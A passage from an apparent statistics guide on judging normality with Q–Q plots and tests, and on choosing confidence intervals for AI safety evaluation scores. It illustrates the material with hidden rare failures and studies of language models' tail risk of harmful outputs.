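| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 70% | 71% | 49% |
| Laplace | 75% | 81% | 71% |
| Uniform | 87% | 99% | 59% |

The rebuilt band is nearly as powerful as the Shapiro–Wilk test at detecting skewed and heavy-tailed scores, and it also shows which part of the distribution departs from normality. An analyst who wants a band on a plot with the mean–SD line should use this version.

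Another population in the study resembles a model with a very rare failure. Each score has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a normal distribution with ten times the usual spread. In samples of 100, the rebuilt band detected this mixture 11% of the time and the Shapiro–Wilk test 10%. About 90% of these samples contain no score from the wider distribution and are therefore normal, so no test with a 5% false-alarm rate could detect the mixture more than about 14% of the time.

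That ceiling also casts doubt on the paper's main recommendation to build the band from the median and Qₙ because this version had the highest power. Its reported power of 25% for the rare-failure mixture is possible only if the band rejected at least 17% of normal samples, so at least some of its apparent advantage comes from extra false alarms.

### Power by sample size

Razali and Yap (2011), in *Power comparisons of Shapiro-Wilk, Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests*, measured how power grows with the number of observations. They simulated 50,000 normal samples at each sample size to find the critical values, then drew 10,000 samples from each of 14 non-normal populations and counted the rejections. The Shapiro–Wilk test was the most powerful of the four overall. The table gives its results at the 5% level for four of the populations. The coverage column, calculated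 from Owen's formula, shows how often the 95% t interval contains the true mean for the population with a skewness of 1.4.

| Prompts | Gamma (skewness 1) | Chi-square (skewness 1.4) | Coverage for skewness 1.4 | Student t, 7 degrees of freedom | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 24% | 90.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 29% | 53% | 92.8% | 13% | 20% |
| 30 | 44% | 75% | 93.5% | 17% | 39% |
| 50 | 69% | 95% | 94.1% | 22% | 74% |
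| 100 | 96% | over 99.9% | 94.6% | 37% | 99.7% |

The normality test is least likely to detect skewness at the sample sizes where the interval is least accurate. With ten prompts and a skewness of 1.4, the interval misses the true average almost twice as often as it should, and the test fails to detect the skewness in three samples out of four. With 100 prompts, the test almost always rejects normality, even though the interval's coverage is almost correct.

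Passing the test with ten prompts is therefore poor evidence that the scores are normal. Suppose an analyst initially considers normal scores and scores with a skewness of 1.4 equally likely. With ten prompts, normal scores pass 95% of the time and the skewed ones about 76% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability that the scores are skewed only from 50% to 44%. A pass with 30 prompts would lower it to 21%, and a pass with 100 would lower it to well below 1%.

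Symmetric departures from normality are even harder to detect in small samples. For the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, the test rejects 9% of samples of ten, hardly more than the 5% it rejects when scores are normal. Failing to detect heavy tails on both sides matters much less, though, because they leave the interval's coverage almost unchanged.

Power also depends on the test. With 30 observations from the gamma population, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had a power of only 11%, compared with 44% for Shapiro–Wilk. Razali and Yap recommend combining a graph with a formal test and the skewness and kurtosis coefficients. This is reasonable with a hundred prompts, but it is less reassuring than it seems with ten, because all of these checks use the same ten numbers and so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

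These figures apply to smooth distributions. With pass/fail or zero-inflated scores, the ties rule out normality even with a handful of prompts, but a small sample can't show how long the tail above the zeros is.

### Can people see more than a test?

Many textbooks recommend judging normality by eye. In all four experiments in *Informal versus formal judgment of statistical models* (Bishara, Li and Conley, 2021), people did worse at this than the best formal tests.

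In the first experiment, 42 psychology students looked at graphs of samples of 60 and judged whether each sample came from a normal population. Half of them did. Some students saw histograms and others saw Q–Q plots. Each student judged 80 graphs without feedback, 320 with the correct answer shown afterwards, and a final 80 without feedback. By the end, the Q–Q group was right 80% of the time and the histogram group 73%. Several formal tests did better on the same samples, and the Shapiro–Wilk test was right about 93% of the time.

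The third experiment was closer to a researcher's actual problem. Its simulated populations had combinations of skewness and kurtosis that other researchers had reported for real variables in psychology and education. The 38 statistics students had to decide whether each population was close enough to normal for a t test to be more powerful than a rank-based alternative. Bishara and colleagues scored both people and normality tests by the probability of ranking a non-normal sample as less normal than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

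| Judge | 30 scores | 120 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Three experts, average | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Shapiro–Wilk test | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The three experts in a fourth experiment, which used the same kinds of plots, had doctorates in quantitative psychology, mathematics and research methodology. Their individual results ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 with 30 scores, so expertise didn't guarantee a good reading. Three people are too few to say much about experts in general, but these results give little support for trusting an experienced reader's judgement over a test.

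People judge a Q–Q plot better when they can compare it with simulated ones. In a line-up, a computer hides the real plot among decoys, typically 19, made from normal samples of the same size. A viewer who hasn't seen the data picks the plot that looks most different. With 19 decoys, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot if the data are normal, so a correct choice counts as rejecting normality at the 5% level. Several viewers can give stronger evidence, although their choices aren't fully independent if they all see the same decoys.

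Loy, Follett and Hofmann ran line-up experiments with Q–Q plots and found that viewers detected non-normality more often than the traditional tests did. Ordinary Q–Q plots also worked better than de-trended ones, which show each point's distance from the line. These results seem to contradict those of Bishara and colleagues, whose participants saw one plot at a time and had to remember how crooked a normal sample can look. A line-up shows normal samples on the same page, which probably explains much of the improvement.

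*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) extends the method to plots of regression residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values. It recommends a line-up as the default first plot, so that the analyst always sees the data alongside the decoys. It also warns that results depend on the viewers' visual skills. A few viewers are enough when the pattern is strong, but weak patterns and complicated plots need more.

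An analyst can use the R package nullabor to make an informal line-up, which hides the real Q–Q plot among decoys simulated from a normal distribution. For a safety evaluation with 30 continuous harm scores, the line-up quickly shows how much the plot of a normal sample of 30 can bend. It works badly for pass/fail or zero-inflated scores because the decoys contain no ties, so a viewer would recognize the real plot by its flat runs whether or not the average had a nearly normal distribution.

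### Thousands of prompts

With large samples, by contrast, the plot and the tests detect departures from normality that no longer affect the interval. In simulations by Razali and Yap, the Shapiro–Wilk test rejected the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom in 58% of samples of 200, 90% of samples of 500 and all 10,000 samples of 2,000. By Owen's formula, the t interval's coverage is essentially 95% at all three sizes.

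The test also rejected the mildly skewed gamma population (skewness 1) in every sample of 2,000. Yet at that size, about 2.7% of intervals would lie wholly below the true average and 2.3% wholly above it, according to Hall's largest correction. This meets even Hesterberg's strict standard for each side.

Simultaneous bands also become very narrow with large datasets. Weine and colleagues note that the band then lies so close to the line that a reader can hardly see how the points fall inside it. They suggest plotting the differences between observed and expected quantiles instead. That makes small departures visible, but the analyst still has to decide whether they matter.

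Bishara and colleagues found that a 5% threshold for the Shapiro–Wilk test was already too high with 120 scores. They used the test to choose between the t test and its rank-based alternative, and counted how often it picked the more powerful one. With 30 scores, its success rate was 84%, against 74% for the students. With 120 scores, the test's rate fell to 73%, while the students' rose to 79%. The test was better at telling the populations apart with more scores, but it rejected too many that were close enough to normal. Lowering the threshold to 0.02% raised its success rate to 87%.

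They conclude that the problem is the threshold rather than the test, and that judging by eye also applies a threshold, just an unstated one. They could find the best threshold because they had simulated the populations and knew which choice was right. An analyst with one set of scores doesn't have that information, and a stricter threshold wouldn't separate harmless heavy tails from harmful skewness. With thousands of prompts, the sample skewness divided by √n is usually a better guide to whether the interval works.

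## Does a straight plot make the interval trustworthy?

A straight plot shows only that the scores in the sample look normally distributed. The model may still have rare, severe failures that none of the test prompts triggered, and these can put the true average outside the interval.

### A severe failure that the sample misses

Suppose a model gives mild responses to 98% of prompts, and their harm scores are normally distributed with mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.03. On the other 2% it complies fully and scores 0.95. The true average is 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.95, or 0.117.

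If 2% of prompts trigger a severe failure and an analyst tests 30 prompts, the chance that none of them triggers one is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. In that case, all 30 scores come from the normally distributed part of the population, and the Q–Q plot is as straight as plots of normal data usually are. A typical 95% t interval for such a sample runs from 0.089 to 0.111, which does not include the true average of 0.117. Intervals from these failure-free samples contain the true average only about 15% of the time.

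A single severe failure in the sample raises the standard deviation from about 0.03 to 0.16 and widens the interval to roughly 0.07 to 0.19, which includes the true average of 0.117. Samples with two, three or four severe failures also give intervals that contain the true average. Over all samples of 30, coverage is about 54%.

An analyst who trusts the interval only when the plot is straight will therefore trust it in the samples where it usually fails. Coverage is 15% among samples that pass a Shapiro–Wilk test at the 5% level and 95% among samples that fail it.

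Among samples with no failures, those with the straightest plots don't give better intervals than the rest either. This is because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, doesn't change the plot's shape, and in normal samples that shape is statistically independent of both the mean and the standard deviation.

The table shows the same population at three sample sizes.

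| Prompts | Samples with no severe failure | Coverage in those samples | Coverage in all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 64% | 71% |
| 30 | 55% | 15% | 54% |
| 100 | 13% | almost 0% | 87% |

When a sample of ten prompts contains none of the severe failures, the interval is often still wide enough to include 0.117. Few samples of 100 prompts miss the failures, but the ones that miss them give a narrow interval that excludes 0.117.

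Cochran's rule doesn't catch the problem either, because a failure-free sample has a skewness near zero.

The example works only if the judge's scores vary even among safe responses, as a moderation classifier's do. If the judge scores every refusal as zero, a sample with no failures gives a horizontal line on the plot and a zero-width interval, which at least looks suspicious.

### Rare in tests, frequent in use

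A 2% failure rate is high compared with some that researchers have measured. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models the 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any attack to get past their safety training. For each request, they generated one response by choosing the most probable next word fragment at every step, then drew 10,000 random responses. They counted a response as harmful if the judge scored it 0.75 or higher.

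| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, 0.3% is one request out of 313. An evaluation with one response per request would record the other 312 as safe, yet the model can produce harmful answers to at least 55 of them.

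Such small probabilities matter because models have many users. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The model would average one harmful output a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so they developed a method based on importance sampling that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely and sample from this unsafe version. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and each safe answer counts as zero. The average of these values estimates the original model's rate of harm. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate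 a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights.

The wording of a request also matters. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. Testing only the original wording would almost certainly miss this.

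These results concern a different quantity from the average. If one output in 10,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0001, and missing that output hardly changes the estimate. A mean-based interval can be accurate enough about the average and still fail to reveal harm that happens every day at deployment scale. In the invented example, the severe failures are frequent enough to affect the average too, contributing 0.019 of the 0.117.

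### When a normality test chooses the analysis

Besides looking at a plot, many researchers run a preliminary test of normality. They then use a t test if the data pass and a rank-based test if they don't. Statisticians have simulated this two-stage procedure, mostly with the Shapiro–Wilk test for the first stage.

In 2006, Schucany and Ng measured the error rate of the one-sample t test, the closest case to an average safety score, on samples that had passed a normality test. They drew samples from normal, uniform, exponential and Cauchy populations (the Cauchy's tails are so heavy that it has no mean) and kept those that passed the Shapiro–Wilk test. For exponential data, the rate of false rejections among the passing samples was far above 5% and rose with sample size. The 95% t interval misses the true mean at the same rate, because it excludes a proposed mean exactly when the 5% t test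 rejects it.

This is a selection effect, because an exponential sample looks normal only if it happens to lack the long right tail, like the samples of medical costs that missed the most expensive patients. Larger samples rarely lack the tail, so the few that look normal are even less typical of the population.

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated comparisons of two groups. They drew pairs of samples with 10 to 50 observations each from exponential, uniform and normal populations, with no true difference between the groups. They checked for normality with the Shapiro–Wilk test, either by requiring both samples to pass or by subtracting each group's mean and testing the pooled residuals once. They drew pairs until 10,000 had passed, ran a t test on each of those and counted the false rejections. They also simulated the full procedure on 100,000 pairs,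 using the t test when the data passed the check and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, when they failed.

The table gives the false rejection rates for exponential data with the preliminary test at the 5% level. The last column is for the version with pooled residuals.

| Observations per group | t test, no check | t test after both samples pass | t test after pooled residuals pass | Whole procedure |
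|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 12.7% | 31.7% | 5.2% |
| 30 | 4.7% | 15.3% | 61.1% | 4.8% |
| 40 | 4.8% | 16.8% | 83.9% | 4.9% |

With 30 observations per group from non-normal populations, the t test had almost the right error rate when nobody checked normality. Among samples that passed a normality check, the error rate was 15% in one case and 61% in another. For normal populations, the rate stayed near 5% with or without the check. This follows because the shape of a normal sample's Q–Q plot is independent of the sample's mean and standard deviation.

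The whole procedure still had an error rate close to 5% in every case. Exponential pairs rarely pass with larger samples. The published rates imply that only about 2% passed the pooled check with 20 observations per group. The very high error rates apply to those few pairs, and the procedure uses the Mann–Whitney test for the rest. Rochon and colleagues conclude that preliminary testing is formally incorrect but did little harm in the cases they examined. They write that "the worst that can be said" is that it's unnecessary.

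The two-stage procedure did have less power than the t test alone. When the two exponential populations differed, the t test detected the difference in 72% of comparisons with 30 observations per group. The two-stage procedure detected it in 61%, because it nearly always switched to the rank test.

The whole procedure's reassuring error rate doesn't hold in the hidden-failure example, where about 52% of samples of 30 pass the Shapiro–Wilk test and their intervals have only 15% coverage. Even if the analyst replaced the interval for every sample that failed the test with one that always contained the true average, overall coverage would rise only from 54% to 56%.

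Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, review this literature and defend checking under certain conditions. They point out that most simulations fix one population in advance, so the check never has different populations to tell apart. In their own simulations, each dataset has some probability of coming from a normal population rather than a non-normal one. Over a wide range of those probabilities, the two-stage procedure often had more power than either test used alone.

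That advantage depends on whether the check can distinguish populations where the t interval works from those where it doesn't. Suppose half of all models have purely normal scores and half have the hidden 2% of severe failures. With 30 prompts, the t interval's coverage is about 74% across all samples, but only about 67% among those that pass the Shapiro–Wilk test. The check lowers coverage here because it excludes the samples in which a severe failure has widened the interval.

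### AI studies that let a test decide

Researchers use the two-stage procedure in AI evaluation today. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested six language models on 80 invented messages from users with unhealthy habits, 20 in each of four areas. Each model answered with no system prompt (standing instructions), with one asking it to be supportive, and with one asking it to strongly validate the user's feelings. GPT-4o rated the responses from 0 to 2 on several dimensions. The researchers averaged the four safety ratings, then averaged across models.

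They ran Shapiro–Wilk tests on the scores under each of the three conditions. If all three passed at the 5% level, they compared the conditions with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares means. Otherwise they used the Friedman test, which ranks the three conditions on each message and compares the ranks. On the safety scores, they used analysis of variance for academic stress and body image, and the Friedman test for loneliness and substance use.

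Readers therefore can't directly compare the results for the four areas, and chance probably influenced which area got which test. With only 20 scores, a Shapiro–Wilk test often misses moderate skewness. It also rejects 5% of normal samples, so if the three tests were independent, about 14% of areas with entirely normal scores would still get the Friedman test. The choice of test doesn't change the main finding that safety scores fell under the strongly validating prompt in all four areas, with p-values below 0.001 for the differences among conditions.

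However, a rank test can give the opposite result to a comparison of averages. Suppose model A has a harm score of 0.10 on all 20 prompts, while model B scores 0.05 on 18 prompts and 0.95 on two. B's average harm is 0.14, which is 40% higher than A's. But with two models, the Friedman test uses only which model scored lower on each prompt, and B scored lower on 18. B would therefore come out as significantly less harmful, with a p-value of about 0.0004.

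Both answers are correct, because B is usually less harmful but does more harm on average. The rank test gives 0.11 and 0.95 the same rank if each is the higher of two scores, so it ignores how severe the worst failures are. An analyst who planned to report average harm but switches to ranks because the scores are skewed is answering a different question, and the two answers are most likely to differ when scores are skewed.

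In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on clinical cases, 40 in each of six categories. One measure gives higher scores to models that extract the relevant facts concisely. Most sets of these scores failed the Shapiro–Wilk test, so the researchers used the Kruskal–Wallis test, a rank test for several groups. When they added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models' averages ranged from 0.64 to 4.98, and the Kruskal–Wallis test gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴¹.

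That p-value is strong evidence that the models' scores differ, but it doesn't provide a margin of error for the averages or for the nearly eightfold ratio between the highest and lowest. The Kruskal–Wallis test also assumes that the seven sets of scores are independent, but all the models answered the same 40 cases. A Friedman test would have accounted for this.

Running both the planned analysis and its replacement is a simple safeguard because it shows readers how much the conclusions depend on the switch. For *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) registered a plan to use t tests, then collected 840 responses to a probability problem from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance of a nurse performing surgery at exactly zero, and the data failed the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality in every condition.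 The researchers switched to rank tests but also ran the planned t tests, and both led to the same conclusions.

### What no interval can guarantee

The hidden-failure problem also affects methods other than the t interval. In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no method can give a useful confidence interval for an average if the scores can be arbitrarily large and the analyst assumes nothing else about their distribution.

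*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that if a method has at least 95% coverage for every distribution with a finite mean, its interval must contain any given number with probability at least 95%, whatever the data's true distribution. So the interval's expected length is infinite. A method that returns short intervals for some distributions must therefore have less than 95% coverage for others.

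*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof that uses a rare, very high score. To illustrate with 30 prompts, suppose a method gives an interval that ends at 1 when all 30 scores are zero. Now take a population in which 97.7% of scores are zero and the other 2.3% are about 88, so the true average is about 2. About half of all 30-score samples from this population contain only zeros. For those samples, the interval ends at 1 and misses the true average, so coverage can't exceed about 50%. Raising the upper limit from 1 to 100 doesn't help, because an even higher rare score can put the true average above 100.

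The argument also works if normal scores replace the zeros. Half of the samples then come entirely from a normal distribution, and their plots look like any other plots of normal data. The theorem also applies to combined procedures, such as drawing a Q–Q plot and using the t interval if the plot is straight or another interval if it's not. The plot and the interval both come from the same 30 scores, so the whole procedure is still a rule for turning 30 scores into an interval.

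This is consistent with the central limit theorem, which describes a growing sample from one fixed population. No single sample size is large enough for every population. Bahadur and Savage's result still holds if we assume a finite variance, since the population with rare scores of 88 has a finite variance.

*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) notes that the limit still applies to any inference about an average that places no restriction on the distribution. An analyst needs outside information, most usefully a known upper bound on the scores.

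Harm scores between 0 and 1 limit the effect of an unseen failure. It can't score more than 1, so a failure that affects 2% of prompts can add at most 0.02 to the average. This limit makes valid intervals of finite length possible, and *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) analyses one of them. The t interval doesn't use the limit, so it can still be unreliable for bounded scores. All the scores in the hidden-failure example could have come from a 0-to-1 scale.

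Intervals are harder to trust when scores have no practical ceiling. The logarithmic scale in *SHARP*, for instance, stretches scores for severe harm so far that a handful of prompts can dominate the average. A very high ceiling helps little more than having none, because the interval still has to allow for scores near the ceiling that don't appear in the sample.

### The case for plots

People who recommend Q–Q plots rarely claim that a straight one proves anything. The textbook chapter *Model checking* says the plot "is not a test". It uses the plot to recognise familiar shapes, such as the curve of a long right tail, that suggest a different statistical model. The chapter objects to formal preliminary tests, partly because they have the least power in small samples, where power matters most. It also warns that most rank tests don't estimate the size of an effect, and prefers methods that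 do, such as the bootstrap.

Shatz (2023), in *Assumption-checking rather than (just) testing*, similarly distinguishes checking an assumption from testing it. He objects that a test reduces every departure from normality to a pass or a fail, without showing what kind of departure it is or how large. He recommends using plots together with measures of the departure's size, and wants researchers to publish the reasons for their decisions.

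Shatz's advice addresses the arbitrary 5% threshold and the lack of detail in a p-value. It can't help with a severe failure missing from the sample, because a plot and a test use the same scores. He acknowledges that visual methods have limits too.

Plots are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. *Using Plots to Check Model Assumptions*, from the website Common Mistakes in Using Statistics, gives this as its first caution and advises checking independence before the shape of the distribution. Shamsudheen and Hennig think informal visual checks are fairly safe if analysts act only on glaring violations they know affect the result. Analysts who followed this rule would rarely reject normal data, so their checks would cause little of the selection that distorts preliminary tests. Shamsudheen and Hennig add that some researchers reject too readily based on a plot.

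In the hidden-failure example, about a third of samples of 30 contain exactly one severe failure, which appears on the plot as a single point far above an otherwise straight row. If the analyst reads that response and confirms that it is harmful, the plot has led them to the most important fact in the evaluation, which is that the model sometimes complies fully.

Deleting the point as an outlier would be the worst reaction. The remaining 29 scores would give a straight plot and a narrow interval around 0.10. If analysts always deleted the severe failures, coverage over all samples would fall from 54% to about 16%.

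Evidence about using a plot to decide whether to use the t interval is indirect. Schucany and Ng used a formal test instead, as did Rochon and colleagues, and neither study used safety scores. Shamsudheen and Hennig explain that nobody can calculate the error rates of a visual check until the analyst states a fixed rule for acting on it. A rule such as "use the t interval only if every point lies inside a simultaneous band" would make a study of plots possible. The invented population doesn't require such a study, because any check that usually passes normal samples will also pass most of the samples without failures.

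Rochon and colleagues quote earlier advice that support for normality "must come from extra-data sources", such as previous trials or pilot studies. For a safety evaluation, this could be a larger set of earlier responses from the same model, graded by the same judge. If the model failed severely on 2% of prompts, 1,000 earlier prompts would include about 20 severe failures, and the chance of seeing none would be about two in a billion. An analyst who found none could confidently rule out a 2% failure rate, provided the new prompts come from the same population as the old ones.

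## What can be reported when the plot cannot decide?

Often the analyst has no earlier responses, only 30 scores and a plot that fits several explanations. The analyst can still report an interval that doesn't require normal scores. The best interval depends mostly on the type of score, which the analyst knows before running any prompts.

### Pass/fail scores

Pass/fail scores are the easiest case. If the prompts are independent draws from a large population with failure rate p, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the distribution's shape is already known and doesn't need checking.

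Suppose a model refuses all 30 harmful prompts in a test. The standard deviation is zero, so the t interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0%, even though 30 refusals can't prove that the model never fails. The upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure rate at which so few failures would have a probability of 2.5%. With no failures, that rate is the solution of (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.025, or 11.6%.

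The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but changes the standard error. It contains every failure rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of prompts. The mean-based interval uses p̂ in the standard error, which is why its width shrinks to zero when p̂ is zero. The Wilson formula uses the candidate rate p instead. With no failures, the upper limit is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²), or 11.4% for 30 prompts.

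| Failures | t interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11.4% | 0% to 11.6% |
| 1 of 30 | −3.5% to 10.2% | 0.6% to 16.7% | 0.1% to 17.2% |
| 8 of 100 | 2.6% to 13.4% | 4.1% to 15.0% | 3.5% to 15.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and give a few lines of Python for each. Their Bayesian interval treats all failure rates as equally likely before the test. For 0 failures in 30, it runs from 0.1% to 11.2%. The lower limit is above zero because the interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end.

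In Arawjo's simulations with 15 prompts, the Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the t interval. Across all sample sizes, its average width was only 2% greater than the t interval's. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true rate 98.6% of the time with 15 prompts and was about 10% wider than the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for that reason.

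The Clopper–Pearson interval's extra width is worth having when a developer wants to claim that the failure rate is no higher than some figure. The interval's upper limit falls below the true rate in at most 2.5% of tests, whatever the true rate and the number of prompts. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, and its lowest coverage in Arawjo's simulations was 90.8%. At low failure rates, though, its errors are mostly harmless for a safety claim. With 50 prompts and a true rate of 2%, the Wilson interval misses the true rate in 7.8% of tests, and in all of them the whole interval is too high.

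Both intervals also show that a small test cannot rule out a low failure rate. With no failures, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 3.6% for 100 prompts, 1.2% for 313 and 0.9% for 400. A developer needs at least 368 prompts without a failure to bring the limit below 1%.

For two models on the same prompts, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, and adds one imaginary prompt to each side:

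a = (failures by A only + 1)/(n + 2)

b = (failures by B only + 1)/(n + 2)

The interval is a − b ± 1.96 × √{[a + b − (a − b)²]/(n + 2)}. In the earlier example, A alone failed on 9 of 100 prompts and B alone on 3, so the interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 13.0 percentage points. The added prompts give the interval some width even when the models never disagree. Its coverage stayed above 90% in every simulated case, including very lopsided ones. Coverage for the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired scores fell as low as 89%.

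### Harm scores and ratings

For harm scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a logit-transformed t interval, or logit-t for short. The logit of a number x is ln[x/(1 − x)], which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. The usual construction has three steps:

1. Convert the average score: L = ln[x̄/(1 − x̄)].
2. Calculate the two ends on the logit scale: L ± t × s/[√n × x̄(1 − x̄)]. Dividing by x̄(1 − x̄) converts the standard error to that scale.
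3. Convert each end, E, back to a score with 1/(1 + e⁻ᴱ).

Converting the interval's ends back from the logit scale keeps them between 0 and 1. SAS's *The SURVEYLOGISTIC Procedure* describes the same approach for predicted probabilities. The analyst converts the average rather than the individual scores because the logit of a zero score is infinite and the average of the logits would measure a different quantity.

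The ten harm scores plotted earlier have a mean of 0.188 and a logit-t interval of 0.06 to 0.45. The interval extends twice as far above the mean as below it, which suits right-skewed scores.

In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, the logit-t interval had 95.4% coverage with 15 prompts, compared with 87.9% for the t interval. Across all combinations of distribution and sample size, the lowest coverage was 90.4% for the logit-t interval and 38% for the t interval. The logit-t interval also works for ratings from 1 to 5 if the analyst first subtracts 1 and divides by 4. Its coverage for ratings was 96.1% with 15 prompts, although the t interval was already adequate for them.

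These results are good, but they aren't a guarantee. The logit-t formula gives no usable interval when every score is zero, so Arawjo's version switches to the Clopper–Pearson interval in zero-width cases. For 30 zeros, the upper limit is then 0.116. If one of those responses scores 0.1 instead, the logit-t formula applies again and the upper limit drops to 0.025, so the model looks much safer even though the sample contains slightly more harm.

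The logit also doesn't help when severe failures are missing from the sample. In the hidden-failure example, a typical sample of 30 mild scores has a logit-t interval of 0.089 to 0.112. This interval is almost identical to the t interval and also misses the true average of 0.117. None of the 14 continuous distributions that Arawjo simulated combines tightly grouped mild scores with a rare severe group, so the 90.4% figure doesn't apply to a model like this one.

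### Intervals that use only the limits of the scale

Some intervals have guaranteed coverage for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. They still need independent prompts, and they are wider because they have to allow for severe failures that the sample may have missed.

The simplest comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For 95% coverage, the interval is

x̄ ± √[ln(40)/(2n)]

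With ten prompts, the margin is 0.43, so the interval for the ten harm scores, cut off at zero, is 0 to 0.62. Before the cut, it is more than twice as wide as the t interval. An evaluation needs 738 prompts to get a margin of 0.05.

The Hoeffding margin does not depend on the standard deviation, so it is the same for a model that always refuses as for one that fails half the time. If the scores vary as much as the scale permits, with half at 0 and half at 1, the Hoeffding interval is only about 39% wider than the usual large-sample interval. For 30 mild scores with a standard deviation of 0.03, it is more than 20 times as wide.

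Empirical Bernstein intervals use the sample standard deviation as well. In a version that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the margin for a two-sided 95% interval is

s × √[2 ln(80)/n] + 7 ln(80)/[3(n − 1)]

The first term resembles an ordinary margin of error. The second allows for the possibility that s is smaller than the true standard deviation, and it is the larger of the two in small samples. With ten prompts it is 1.14, which is more than the whole scale. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.27, this interval is narrower than Hoeffding's only with more than about 330 prompts.

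| Interval | Ten harm scores | Thirty mild scores, no severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| t | −0.004 to 0.38 | 0.089 to 0.111 |
| Logit-t | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.089 to 0.112 |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 0.62 | 0 to 0.35 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.47 |

Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed a narrower alternative that works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be m, an imaginary gambler bets on each score before seeing it. A bet that scores will be lower than m multiplies the gambler's money by

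1 + f × (m − x)/(1 − m)

where x is the next score and f, between 0 and 1, is the boldness of the bet. If m really is the true average, the bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The analyst therefore rules out any m at which the gambler gets that rich. To obtain limits on both sides, the gambler puts half the money on low scores and half on high ones.

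The upper limit depends on how boldly the gambler bets. Suppose all 30 scores are zero. With f = 1, each zero multiplies the money on low scores by 1/(1 − m), and the upper limit is 0.116, the same as Clopper–Pearson's. But a single score of 1, a severe failure, would wipe out that half of the money. With f = 1/2, some of it would survive, but the upper limit for 30 zeros rises to 0.21. Practical versions adjust f before each new score, using only the earlier ones. The result can depend on the order of the prompts, so the analyst should fix that order in advance. The analyst can keep adding prompts and stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

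For the 30 mild scores, even the boldest bets on low scores give an upper limit of about 0.20, compared with the t interval's 0.111. Most of this gap is unavoidable. If 11% of prompts triggered a failure with a score of 1, the true average would be about 0.20, but a sample of 30 would contain no such failures 3% of the time. A much narrower interval requires assuming that these failures are rarer than the sample can show.

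### The bootstrap and its Q–Q plot

The bootstrap replaces the standard error formula with resampling. The analyst draws ten scores at random from the ten observed harm scores, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages them. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the percentile bootstrap interval, which here runs from about 0.07 to 0.37. Its upper end is slightly lower than the t interval's, which already tends to be too low for skewed scores. About 35% of the resamples don't include the score of 0.90.

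A Q–Q plot of these 10,000 averages is more relevant to the interval than a plot of the scores, because the central limit theorem is about the distribution of the average. With 75 zeros and 75 ones, the plot of the scores has two flat runs, but the plot of the bootstrap averages is almost straight, with only tiny steps, which is a correct sign that the mean-based interval works. The bootstrap averages of the ten harm scores have a skewness of about 0.67, so their plot curves upward.

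The smoothness of this plot can mislead because its 10,000 points all come from ten scores, and drawing more resamples adds no information about the model. A formal normality test on the averages is useless because the analyst can make it reject normality for almost any slight departure by drawing more resamples.

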